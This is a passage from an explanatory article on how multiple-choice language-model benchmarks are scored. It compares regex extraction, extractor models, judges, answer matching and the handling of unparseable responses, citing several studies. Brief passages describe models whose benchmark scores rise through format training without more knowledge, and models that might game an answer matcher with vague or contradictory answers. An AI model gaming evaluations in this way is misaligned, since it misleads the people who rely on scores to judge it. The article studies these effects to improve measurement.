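| LM Eval Harness (lm-eval) | 65.9% |
| UltraEval | 59.5% |
| xFinder | about 95% |

Even the best of the three sets of patterns got more than one response in five wrong. Pattern matching also did poorly across all the question types in the study, which included mathematical answers. The best harness averaged 74.38% accuracy, compared with 93.42% for the smallest xFinder model, which has 500 million parameters.

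Other evaluators have found that their patterns are almost always correct. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports three errors in a manual check of 200 extractions, an accuracy of 98.5%. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports an accuracy of at least 98% for every model it tested. That figure counts a rule as correct if it returned nothing for a response that chose no option, such as a refusal.

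These figures are compatible with the xFinder results. An evaluator who writes both the prompt and the pattern can make them match, whereas Yu and colleagues tested ready-made patterns on answers whose format the prompt had not specified. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that the extraction method had only a minor effect on MMLU-Pro scores, since their solved examples show the model the desired ending five times before it answers.

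A manual check can miss a rule's failure on one model if it includes too few of that model's responses. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* covers 31 models, so a random sample of 200 contains about six or seven responses from each. If a rule misread half of one model's answers, the sample would contain about three such errors, and the rule's overall accuracy would still look excellent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* used 100 responses per model, enough to reveal such a failure.

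Extraction errors can change how models rank because they affect some models' scores more than others. Yu and colleagues scored the same responses from ten models, including Microsoft's Phi-2, with the different extraction methods, and the order of the models changed with the method.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found large ranking shifts in a newer set of 36 models. On multiple-choice tasks, scoring with patterns moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places and Gemma-3 4B up six. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, and many medium-sized and large ones made almost none on multiple-choice questions. But Qwen-3 32B's fall shows that larger models can still match a pattern poorly. When scores are close together, a model can fall many places by losing a few points.

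Yu and colleagues also worry that models may adapt their responses to formats that are easy to extract with text patterns. Training can change how often a model follows a format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to reduce the share of responses without the requested answer line from 24% to 2.5%. This helps users who need that format, but on a knowledge test with a strict extraction rule, it could raise the score without the model knowing any more.

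### Why judgment accuracy is higher than extraction accuracy

Yu and colleagues also measured *judgment accuracy*, the share of responses that the whole procedure correctly marks as right or wrong. For xFinder, it reached 97.61%. Judgment accuracy is usually higher than extraction accuracy because some extraction errors don't change the mark. For example, if the key is B and the model chooses C, the response correctly gets zero even if the rule finds no answer or misreads C as D.

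Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly, and a rule misses 20% of both its right and its wrong answers but reads the rest properly. It misses 12 right answers, which the harness wrongly marks as wrong, and 8 wrong ones, which it marks correctly. Extraction accuracy is 80%, while judgment accuracy is 88%. In general, if a is the model's true accuracy and m the share of responses that the rule misses, and misses are equally common among right and wrong answers, then:

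judgment accuracy = 1 − m · a

measured accuracy = a · (1 − m)

Under the first formula, the rule looks most accurate on weak models. With the same 20% miss rate, its judgment accuracy is 94% for a model that gets 30% of the items right and 82% for one that gets 90% right. Under the second formula, stronger models lose more points. The weaker model's score falls from 30% to 24% and the stronger one's from 90% to 72%, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 48.

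A right answer loses its point when the rule misreads it, but a misread wrong answer gains one if the rule happens to return the key. Suppose, as before, that errors are equally common among right and wrong answers. If e is the share of responses with any extraction error, and r is the probability that an error turns a wrong answer into the key, then judgment accuracy is 1 − e · (a + (1 − a) · r). For misses, r is zero. For a random misreading on a four-option item, r is one third, because the rule returns one of the three options that the model did not choose.

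Judgment accuracy is more relevant when only the score matters. Extraction accuracy is more informative for improving the extraction rule or studying which distractors a model chooses, because it also counts errors that don't change the mark.

### Reasoning models and five extraction rules

Long reasoning gives a pattern more text in which to go wrong. A reasoning model may consider every option, reject its first choice and state the result in mathematical notation. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested how much the extraction rule affects the scores of such models. They ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two smaller models from DeepSeek on MMLU, and compared five rules:

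- *strict-match* takes the text after an exact phrase such as "The answer is".
- *flexible-extract* takes a letter in parentheses near the end.
- *instructed-format* adds a request for a field such as "answer": "C" to the prompt and looks for that field.
- *answer-is-correct* accepts many phrasings, including "X is the answer".
- *last-extract* takes the last single capital letter.

The models' ranking changed with the rule. Under strict-match, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came first, followed by the 32-billion and 14-billion versions. Under answer-is-correct, the 14-billion version came first and the 8-billion version came third. The two DeepSeek models also swapped places.

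In one response, Qwen3 32B gave the text of the option instead of its letter and wrapped it in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Strict-match found no answer. Last-extract returned C, but the letter came from a unit of measurement in the option's text. Extraction can also fail when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, because a pattern that matches "X is correct" may pick up a true statement that the model has ruled out.

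Jo and colleagues then tried the rules on MMLU-Pro, along with lm-eval's own rule for that benchmark. The last column of the table shows their proposed remedy, Answer Regeneration.

| Model | strict-match | flexible-extract | instructed-format | answer-is-correct | last-extract | lm-eval's MMLU-Pro rule | Answer Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 15.3% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 72.1% | 77.0% |
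| Qwen3 14B | 13.0% | 47.1% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.7% | 47.1% | 45.8% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 6.8% | 38.0% | 38.7% | 37.6% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 10.9% | 41.3% | 49.7% | 53.5% | 45.3% | 58.3% | 66.4% |

With patterns alone, Qwen3 32B scores between 15.3% and 72.1% depending on the rule, a far wider range than the gaps between the three Qwen3 models under any one rule. Qwen3 14B beats it by about seven points under instructed-format and trails it by about three under answer-is-correct. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the first five rules, because the researchers had designed them for MMLU. Instructed-format also changes the prompt, so part of its effect may come from different responses.

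### Asking the model for its answer again

Answer Regeneration avoids searching the reasoning for the chosen option. The harness gives the model the original prompt and the model's own response, adds "Answer:" and runs the model once more with reasoning switched off. It can then compare the probabilities of the labels, which is label-probability scoring after the reasoning. If the model's interface doesn't reveal those probabilities, the harness can use a simple pattern to find the answer in the short new output.

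On MMLU, Answer Regeneration beat the best pattern for each model by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and Qwen3 32B moved ahead of Qwen3 14B. Jo and colleagues regard the new order as more plausible because larger models in a family usually perform better, but this is weak evidence, since a faulty rule could produce the expected order by accident. The higher scores are not conclusive either, because a method that always returns an option avoids the zeros for unparseable responses. A human check of 300 responses on which the patterns and Answer Regeneration disagreed is more convincing. Jo and colleagues labelled by hand the answer that the reasoning supported, and Answer Regeneration agreed with these labels much more often than the patterns did.

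The method also returns an option when the reasoning is incomplete. Jo and colleagues limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's outputs did not finish reasoning, mostly because the model had begun to repeat itself. On these outputs, the best pattern for Qwen3 14B, answer-is-correct, found no answer in 43.6%. The best pattern for Qwen3 8B, last-extract, found no answer in only 4.4% but returned a wrong answer in 53.6%. Answer Regeneration scored better than the patterns on these outputs, but some of its answers may be new guesses that are not in the original response.

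Jo and colleagues acknowledge that even after complete reasoning, the second run may produce a different answer from the one the model originally stated. Their experiments using other models for the second run suggest that this can distort scores. When Gemma 3 1B, which has only about a billion parameters, generated the final answers from Qwen3 32B's outputs, the score was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3 32B generated them itself. But R1-Llama's score rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3 8B supplied the final answers. Qwen3 8B, the stronger model, may have interpreted the reasoning more accurately, or it may have corrected some of R1-Llama's mistakes. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using the tested model for both steps, so that any knowledge added in the second run is its own.

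## Using a second language model to read the answer

A human reader can easily tell that "It must be (D). Unlike hepatitis B, it spreads through food" gives D as the answer. Language models often can too, so many evaluators pass each response to a second model and ask it which option the response gives.

An *extractor model* is a second language model that reads the chosen option from a response. Some extractors, like xFinder, are trained for this one job, but evaluators can also give a general-purpose model suitable instructions. The extractor usually receives the question and the options along with the response, because it has to recognise "it measures pressure" as option B:

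ĉᵢ = e(qᵢ, Cᵢ, tᵢ)

Here e is the extractor, and the other symbols mean the same as in the accuracy formula.

### Extractors, judges and answer matching

Two other methods that use a second model are easy to confuse with extraction. A *judge* decides whether a response is correct. Some judges receive the key, while others rely on their own knowledge. In *answer matching*, the tested model gets the question without the options and writes a free-form answer, and the second model decides whether that answer means the same as the key.

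| Method | What the tested model sees | What the second model sees | What the second model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor model | "What does a barometer measure?" and the options | Question, options and response | B, or no answer |
| Judge | The question, with or without options | Question and response, sometimes also the key | Right or wrong |
| Answer matching | The question only | Question, response and the key's text, "pressure" | Match or no match |

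Extracting the chosen option requires the least knowledge of the subject. Someone who has never heard of a barometer can see that "the answer is (B)" chooses B, and can check an extractor's output the same way. But a model that judges whether the answer is correct without the answer key has to know what barometers measure.

Human checks of judges have given mixed results. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used a judge for open questions. On MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, a human check showed that the judge marked too many answers correct, so the researchers used simple text rules to extract the chosen option and compared it with the key. The rules found no option in only 1.5% of 345,600 responses.

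Srivastava, Cao and Wang had better results with judges in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025). They scored 100 responses per dataset by hand and with several automatic methods. On ARC's Easy Set, human scorers and GPT-4 Turbo each counted 75 correct responses from SmolLM2 1.7B, while the researchers' text patterns found only 8. Across four datasets and two models, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human verdict on 99% to 100% of responses. The cheaper GPT-4o mini was mostly as good, but on the ARC Challenge Set it gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 76 instead of 82. Patterns that miss nine in ten correct answers are easy to beat, so the comparison is better evidence that the judges are accurate than that patterns in general are weak.

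### Instructions for an extractor

*QVAC Genesis III* (Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of extractor instructions. The team had trained small science models and needed to score their often untidy responses. Their prompt tells the extractor to report only the response's final answer, without solving the question or judging whether the answer is right. If the response corrects itself, the corrected answer counts. If it names several answers without settling on one, the extractor returns "MULTIPLE_ANSWERS", and if it names none, "NO_ANSWER". Small models sometimes go on to invent and answer further questions, which the prompt tells the extractor to ignore.

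The extractor distinguishes missing answers from conflicting ones, so an evaluator can see why a response has no usable answer. For one weak model, the extractor found no answer in 20.6% of MMLU responses and conflicting answers in another 16.9%. A pattern that takes the first match would have returned an option for many of the responses with conflicting answers.

Other evaluators combine extractors with patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* uses GPT-4o mini as the extractor, and its reading takes precedence over the pattern's. The extractor can write at most four tokens, so it has no room to reason. *LEMON* (2026), a benchmark about instructional videos, uses patterns first and passes the remaining responses to GPT-4o with an instruction to "infer the most probable choice". This order saves money because most responses never reach GPT-4o, but the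 instruction encourages guessing when a response contains no clear choice.

### Comparing extraction methods with human readers

Molfese and colleagues tested how well patterns, label probabilities and extractors agree with people. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, on ARC's Challenge Set, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked. They used four kinds of prompt:

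- The *free* prompt asks for the correct answer without saying how to write it.
- The *chain-of-thought* prompt asks for reasoning, followed by "Answer:" and a letter.
- The *constrained* prompt asks for exactly "Answer:" and a letter.
- The *few-shot* prompt gives five solved examples.

Four annotators then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux responses, 250 for each kind of prompt, and recorded the chosen option or "no valid answer". They saw neither the key nor the model's name. All four read the same 200 responses, to measure how well they agreed, and each read another 200 alone.

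The measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. If the four letters are about equally common, pₑ is about 25%, so readers who agree on 90% of responses have a kappa of about 0.87. Molfese and colleagues multiply kappa by 100, so they would report this as 87, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

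| Compared with human readers | Free | Chain of thought | Constrained | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Label probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen (500 million parameters) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Other human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The extractors do little or no better than patterns when the prompt fixes the form of the answer, by instruction or by example. They are clearly better than patterns on free responses and chains of thought, but still well below the human level. If chance agreement is 25%, the patterns differ from the human reading on about 12% of chain-of-thought responses, xFinder-Llama on about 8%, and a second human reader on about 2%.

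With only 250 responses per prompt, small differences mean little. The smaller xFinder model beat the larger one by about one response with chain of thought, and the larger one beat the patterns by about ten. Molfese and colleagues had also adjusted the patterns to the most common forms in a sample of the responses, an advantage that ready-made patterns lack.

### How answer format affects accuracy

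A constrained prompt makes extraction almost perfect, but Molfese and colleagues found that it can lower the accuracy of the answers. When xFinder reads the responses, average accuracy on MMLU-Redux is 1.7 points lower with the constrained prompt than with the free one, and 2.5 points lower in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The prompt made little difference in the humanities, probably because these questions depend more on remembering facts than on working through steps, although solved examples helped somewhat.

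The chosen extraction method can hide the benefit of reasoning. The table compares the constrained and chain-of-thought prompts on MMLU-Redux.

| Model | Constrained, patterns | Chain of thought, patterns | Constrained, xFinder | Chain of thought, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 67.8% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
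| Phi-4-mini | 65.4% | 70.2% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.4% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.5% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | 43.3% | 43.7% |

When patterns are used to extract the answers, reasoning lowers the scores of three models by four to five points and barely changes the average over all eight. With xFinder, reasoning lowers almost none of the scores and raises the average from 57.9% to 60.3%. Much of the apparent loss comes from extraction, so an evaluator who used only patterns could wrongly conclude that small models gain nothing from chain of thought.

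The constrained prompt probably lowers accuracy because it leaves no room for reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt also prescribes the last line, but its accuracy is higher. Solved examples are another compromise, and they gave nearly perfect extraction and the highest average accuracy on MMLU-Redux, 60.7% with xFinder. But they don't fully replace reasoning, since the four strongest models in the table did better with chain of thought.

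Even long reasoning brought these small models only modest gains. Molfese and colleagues measured how many characters come before the stated answer. As that number rose from about 100 to about 1,000, scores rose by only 0.6 points on MMLU-Redux and 1.2 points, or six questions, on OpenBookQA. They suspect that extractors also struggle with longer responses, which would hide part of the gain. The limit of 512 tokens per response may also have hidden some of it.

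### Responses that contradict themselves

In most disagreements between xFinder and the annotators, xFinder returned a letter for a response that the annotators had labelled as having no valid answer. They gave this label to 58 of the 1,000 responses, 29 of which came from the chain-of-thought prompt. The most common reason was conflicting answers (23 responses), followed by reaching the length limit (15) and failing to engage with the options (12).

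One of these responses was to a question about the continent where most Venus figurines, small prehistoric statues of women, have been found. The model explained at length that most come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". In another, the model went through four statements about a function and concluded that each one was the correct answer. xFinder assigned one option to each response.

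To measure this weakness, Molfese and colleagues built a test set called MMLU-Adversarial. For half of it, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash replace the final answer in a real response with a different option and leave the reasoning unchanged. For the other half, Gemini wrote justifications for several options of the same question. They checked the results by hand and kept 1,000 responses of each kind. An extractor should label all of them as having no valid answer.

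| Correctly labelled as having no valid answer | Contradictory reasoning | Multiple answers |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder-Llama | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder-Qwen | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The failure on contradictory reasoning is partly a disagreement about definitions. xFinder defines the answer as the statement after the reasoning, so "Africa" is the chosen option in the first example. An exam marker who looks only at the final answer would agree. The failure on multiple answers is harder to defend, because there is no good reason to prefer one of the four conclusions over the others.

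Checks on ordinary responses may miss this problem because such cases are rare. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, evaluated 100 extracted answers and flagged five for human review. Only one was a clear extraction error, in which the tested model had revised its answer but the extractor kept the old one. Three others came from responses that contradicted themselves. The researchers judged the extractor's reading of these reasonable and put its accuracy at 98% to 99%. That figure would be lower if the extractor were required to return "no answer" for contradictory responses. The human reviewer also checked only ten of the unflagged answers, so the review may have missed some errors.

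### When the extractor solves the question

An extractor that is given the question and the options can answer the question itself. If it does so when a response is unclear, the tested model gets credit for the extractor's answer. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder for this with responses that don't select an option, for which the correct output is always "no valid answer". One response lists the options and adds that the correct one is straightforward to identify, without naming it. Another consists of "The correct option is:" followed by all the options.

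| Response, on MMLU-Redux | xFinder-Llama returned an option | Share of these that matched the key | xFinder-Qwen returned an option | Share of these that matched the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a correct option …" | 58.9% | 68.2% | 45.7% | 29.3% |
| "The correct option is:" and all options | 15.3% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 23.1% |

The two extractors fail in different ways. The options xFinder-Qwen returns match the key about as often as random guesses would. xFinder-Llama returns an option less often for the bare list, but its options match the key about 70% of the time, so it must be solving many of the questions. For the same list, 89.9% of its options matched the key on both OpenBookQA and ARC, which are easier benchmarks.

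A more capable extractor can therefore distort scores more than a weaker one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain no valid answer and the extractor returns an option for 60 of them. If it picks randomly among four options, the tested model gets credit for about 15 extra correct answers, which raises its score by 1.5 percentage points. If 68% of the 60 match the key, the model gets credit for about 41, which raises its score by about 4 percentage points. Models that often give unclear responses benefit more than models that always state their choice. But Molfese and colleagues wrote their test responses to provoke this error, and ordinary unclear responses may trigger it less often.

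Results from Vitabile and colleagues suggest that an extractor with strict instructions can avoid the problem. They ran three extractors on the same MMLU responses from a weak 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Extractor | Miss rate | Accuracy | Accuracy among extracted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.2% | 16.0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27.5% | 16.3% | 22% |

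All three extractors are far larger than the tested model and could probably have solved many of the questions. If they had solved them, accuracy among the extracted answers would have been well above chance, but it stayed slightly below 25%. Evaluators could test any extractor the same way, by running it on responses from a model that only guesses and checking that the extracted answers score at chance.

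The extractors in the table also disagree about what counts as an answer. Their miss rates differ by up to 11 points, but the accuracies differ by only about one point, because most of the weak model's answers that only some extractors found were incorrect. A stronger model would get more of these answers right, so the choice of extractor would affect its score more.

General-purpose models can be poor extractors. GPT-4 extracted only about 70% of answers correctly when Yu and colleagues used it on tasks that xFinder had not seen in training. Newer models with better instructions may do much better, but evaluators still have to test them on responses that people have labelled.

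### Trained classifiers against a simple rule

A smaller alternative is a classifier, a model that can only assign a response to one of a fixed set of labels. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compares several classifiers with a simple rule. These classifiers build on RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model that reads text but does not generate it. The classifier takes the response with one option at a time, estimates the probability that they match, and returns the most probable option.

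The rule splits each option into words and numbers and scores the option by the share of these that appear in the response. It picks the option with the highest score. If options tie for first place or nothing matches, it returns no answer.

Stroligo and colleagues tested both approaches on responses that four people had labelled: 1,068 to a psychological questionnaire, 481 to ARC and 498 to MMLU-Pro. The rule performed best overall. The strongest type of classifier reached 90% on the questionnaire, 83% on ARC and 65% on MMLU-Pro. A smaller version matched the rule's 96% on the questionnaire but reached only 60% on ARC and 59% on MMLU-Pro.

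The classifiers were particularly bad at recognising invalid responses. Some returned no answer only when the probabilities were spread widely across the options, and these never recognised an invalid response on ARC or MMLU-Pro. On ARC, 3% of responses were invalid, so this lowered their accuracy by at most three points. On MMLU-Pro, 22% were invalid, so these classifiers could not score above 78%, even if they classified every valid response correctly.

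The rule also has weaknesses, such as assigning an option to an invalid response. One question in the study offers the options "1. never or seldom" and "3. sometimes", and one response is "1. sometimes". The people who labelled the responses treated this as invalid because the number and the word belong to different options. The rule gives the first option a score of one quarter and the third a score of one half, so it returns "3. sometimes".

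These results are compatible with the good results for xFinder. Stroligo and colleagues' classifiers are smaller, do not take the question as input, and were trained mainly on sentences made by inserting options into templates, whereas xFinder was trained on real model responses. Their study also excluded responses on which the annotators disagreed, fewer than 10%, and understanding the text may matter most for these. But the study shows that adding a second model is not enough to outperform a careful rule.

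### Removing the options from the question

Extraction keeps the multiple-choice format, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, recommend dropping the options where possible because they give a model help that an ordinary question does not. To show this, they trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the key from the options alone. It picked the key on 39% of MMLU items, where chance is 25%, and on 41% of MMLU-Pro items, where chance is about 10%.

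One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The key, "0", stands out because it is the only one of the ten options without the unit J/K. When Gemma 3 27B answered the question without the options, it calculated 2.89 J/K, the change for the gas alone. None of the options has this value, so seeing them can also help a model detect the mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models whose answer matches no option often try again or check the options one by one.

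They first tested answer matching on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A program can check these answers by rule, which gives a reliable standard for comparison. The measure is *Scott's π*, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. If one method marks a share p of responses as correct and the other a share q, then:

π = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

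pₑ = ((p + q) / 2)² + (1 − (p + q) / 2)²

Suppose the standard marks 60% of responses as correct, another method marks 80% as correct, and they agree on 75% of responses. The two rates average 70%, so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and π is about 0.40. This is well below the raw agreement of 75% because much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

| Method, for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B | Scott's π |
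|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the key | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option assessed separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did much better than a judge with 671 billion because it was given the answer key and only had to recognise an equivalent answer. The model's accuracy was about 50% when it assessed each option separately and 52% with answer matching, but the two methods often counted different problems as solved, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

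The value for ordinary multiple choice can be low even if the harness marked every option correctly, because the model could choose an answer that it could not have produced. In 85% of the disagreements, only multiple choice counted the answer as correct. Someone who wants to know how well a model chooses between given options, such as listed treatments, may still prefer multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues concede that it reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests.

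### How closely answer matching agrees with people

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, no program can reliably check free-form answers, so two of the researchers graded them by hand, using web searches and calculators. They graded about 800 responses per benchmark from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. They also marked whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both conditions.

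Recent large matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 4B came close. Judges without the answer key agreed less well with the humans. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Answer matching depends on recent models, though. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023, was a poor matcher.

The method also changes scores and rankings. On the selected GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than with multiple choice, and the best of the models tested in 2025 scored about 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell. Replacing one recent matcher with another caused no significant changes in rank. Cost is not a great obstacle, because the tested models wrote shorter responses when they saw no options, which saved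 roughly enough to pay for the matcher.

The main practical limit is the supply of suitable questions. "Which of the following is correct?" makes no sense without the options, and selecting suitable questions removed more than half of the original items. Law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so the remaining test leans towards subjects with numerical answers. A model might also raise its score by giving vague or contradictory answers, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues found in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) that such tactics generally lowered scores.

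### Dependence on the answer key

Answer matching removes the options but still relies on the key, so if the barometer item's key is mistakenly "temperature", a perfect matcher marks "pressure" as wrong. The high agreement with human graders is not evidence against this problem, because they also compared each response with the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faulty keys from MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks that reuse its questions.

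A wrong key may lower a model's score more in answer matching than in multiple choice. When the options are visible, a model that finds no correct answer among them can still pick the faulty key by guessing. Without the options, it is unlikely to write "temperature" by accident. Questions with several correct answers cause a similar loss if the key gives only one of them, because the model can't see which one the question's author intended.

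Chandak and colleagues respond to the second problem by selecting questions with a single correct answer, and they suggest that benchmark authors list all acceptable answers. Neither measure corrects a wrong key. But a wrong key affects extraction equally, because the harness compares the extracted option with the same key, so this is a reason to check keys rather than to prefer multiple choice.

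A judge that works without the key doesn't depend on the key being correct, but it accepts too many wrong answers. A judge that has the key might detect an error in it, but it then has to choose between the key and its own answer, and it may overrule correct keys as well. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats overruling the key as a failure because it defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference answer it receives.

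*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) instead gives the judge a factual note in addition to the reference answers, a method called FactForm. In one example, the reference answers were out of date and an ordinary judge gave a correct answer zero points, but the note supported the answer. If an answer matches the reference, FactForm accepts it without comparing it with the note, although a separate check for serious errors can still lower its score. The method is therefore better suited to accepting correct answers that a key rejects than to catching wrong answers that a key accepts. Someone also has to supply a reliable note for every question.

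## Unparseable responses and how they are counted

Text patterns and extractor models both fail to find an option in some responses. An evaluator can count these responses as wrong, leave them out or replace them with a guess, and this choice can change which of two models ranks higher. The best choice depends partly on why the answer is missing.

### Why an answer is missing

The table lists the main causes, with examples for the barometer item. An *API* (application programming interface) is the connection a harness uses to send prompts to a model on another company's servers.

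| Cause | Example | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual format | "My choice is the second one." | The model's wording and the extraction rule |
| Refusal | "I can't help with exam questions." | The model |
| Safety block | No text, only a notice that a content filter stopped the response | The service that offers the model |
| Token limit | "A barometer reacts to the weight of the air, which means that" | The test set-up if the limit is low, otherwise the model |
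| Endless repetition | "Let me check C again. Let me check C again. Let me check" | The model |
| Several answers | "B and D are both correct." | The model, or an ambiguous item |
| Label and text disagree | "C. pressure" | The model |
| "None of these" | "A barometer measures none of these." | The model, or an item with no correct option |
| API error | No text, only the message "rate limit exceeded" | The test set-up |

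If a response gives several answers, or a label that doesn't match its text, the harness records a missing answer only if its parsing rule is strict or its extractor can return "no single choice". Otherwise, it records an ordinary answer.

A refusal is text that the model writes, whereas a safety block comes from a separate filter that checks the prompt or the response. If the harness saves only an empty response, the evaluator can't tell a block from a technical fault. Someone choosing a commercial service should count refusals and blocks the same way, because the user gets no answer in either case. For someone measuring what a model knows about viruses, neither a refusal nor a block is evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

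When a response hits the token limit, it is harder to decide whether the model or the evaluator is at fault. A response cut off during its reasoning never gives an answer, even if the reasoning was correct up to that point. The evaluator sets the limit, but every test needs one, and using 50,000 tokens on a school question is a weakness in the model. Responses that repeat endlessly also hit the limit, and they look the same as unfinished reasoning in a summary of the results. Raising the limit helps only with unfinished reasoning, so someone has to read the ends of the responses to tell the two apart.

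Sometimes the best available response doesn't choose an option, such as when the picture a question depends on is missing or wrong. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)*, Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues (2025) tested models on school exam questions that include pictures. Their text patterns found no option in about half of the responses, so they had GPT-4o mini read those. GPT-4o mini also noted whether a response reported a missing or wrong picture, as in "An image is required to answer this question."

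In one experiment, the researchers replaced each picture with an unrelated one. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected the mismatch more often than the two OpenAI models in the comparison, yet it scored only 12.1% on the Persian questions, while GPT-4o scored 24.7%. Gemini probably lost many points by correctly objecting to the picture instead of guessing. When the correct picture was included, however, Gemini wrongly reported it missing in 9.17% of its responses to Persian questions. Correct and mistaken objections both score zero.

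### Missing answers in Epoch AI's provider tests

Technical faults can lower a model's score by many points. Developers of open models publish the model itself, and companies called *providers* run it on their servers and sell access. Epoch AI tested how much the provider matters by running GPQA Diamond on several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6 and two versions of Kimi K2. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts.

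Epoch AI found several causes of missing answers:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived. This mostly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers.
- Some returned empty or cut-off responses even though the model had not reached the token limit.
- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, even if the request set a higher one.
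- A few responses took longer than the ten minutes that the test allowed.
- In rare cases, the model repeated part of its response until it reached the token limit, which Epoch AI calls a "doom loop".

Only the last of these comes mainly from the model. Epoch AI also left out providers whose token limits were too low for a fair test. For example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and some providers allow fewer.

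When a request failed, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and counted the item as wrong if every retry failed. If 10 of the 198 items still failed and the model answered 80% of the others correctly, its score would be about 76% instead of 80%. This loss would be hard to recognise from the score alone, because Epoch AI saw averages between 74% and 80% for gpt-oss when it varied only the prompt and the sampling settings.

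Epoch AI counted API errors as wrong answers when it compared providers, because a provider that often returns nothing is a bad one. On its Benchmarking Hub, where it publishes results for models, it instead makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in what it calls pathological cases. Both policies make sense, because an API error is evidence about the provider but not about the model's knowledge of physics.

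Repeating a request is harmless if the error had nothing to do with the question, as with most rate limits. But timeouts mainly affect long responses, which are more common on hard questions. If the harness repeats the request until one response is short enough, it favours attempts with less reasoning. Repeating requests after unparseable responses has a similar drawback, since it gives a model extra attempts only on items where it failed to state an answer.

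A low miss rate doesn't rule out provider faults. For example, the provider Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. Even if the responses were readable, they did not measure what the evaluator intended. Epoch AI also found that providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Such faults are most likely soon after a model's release, when evaluators want to test it.

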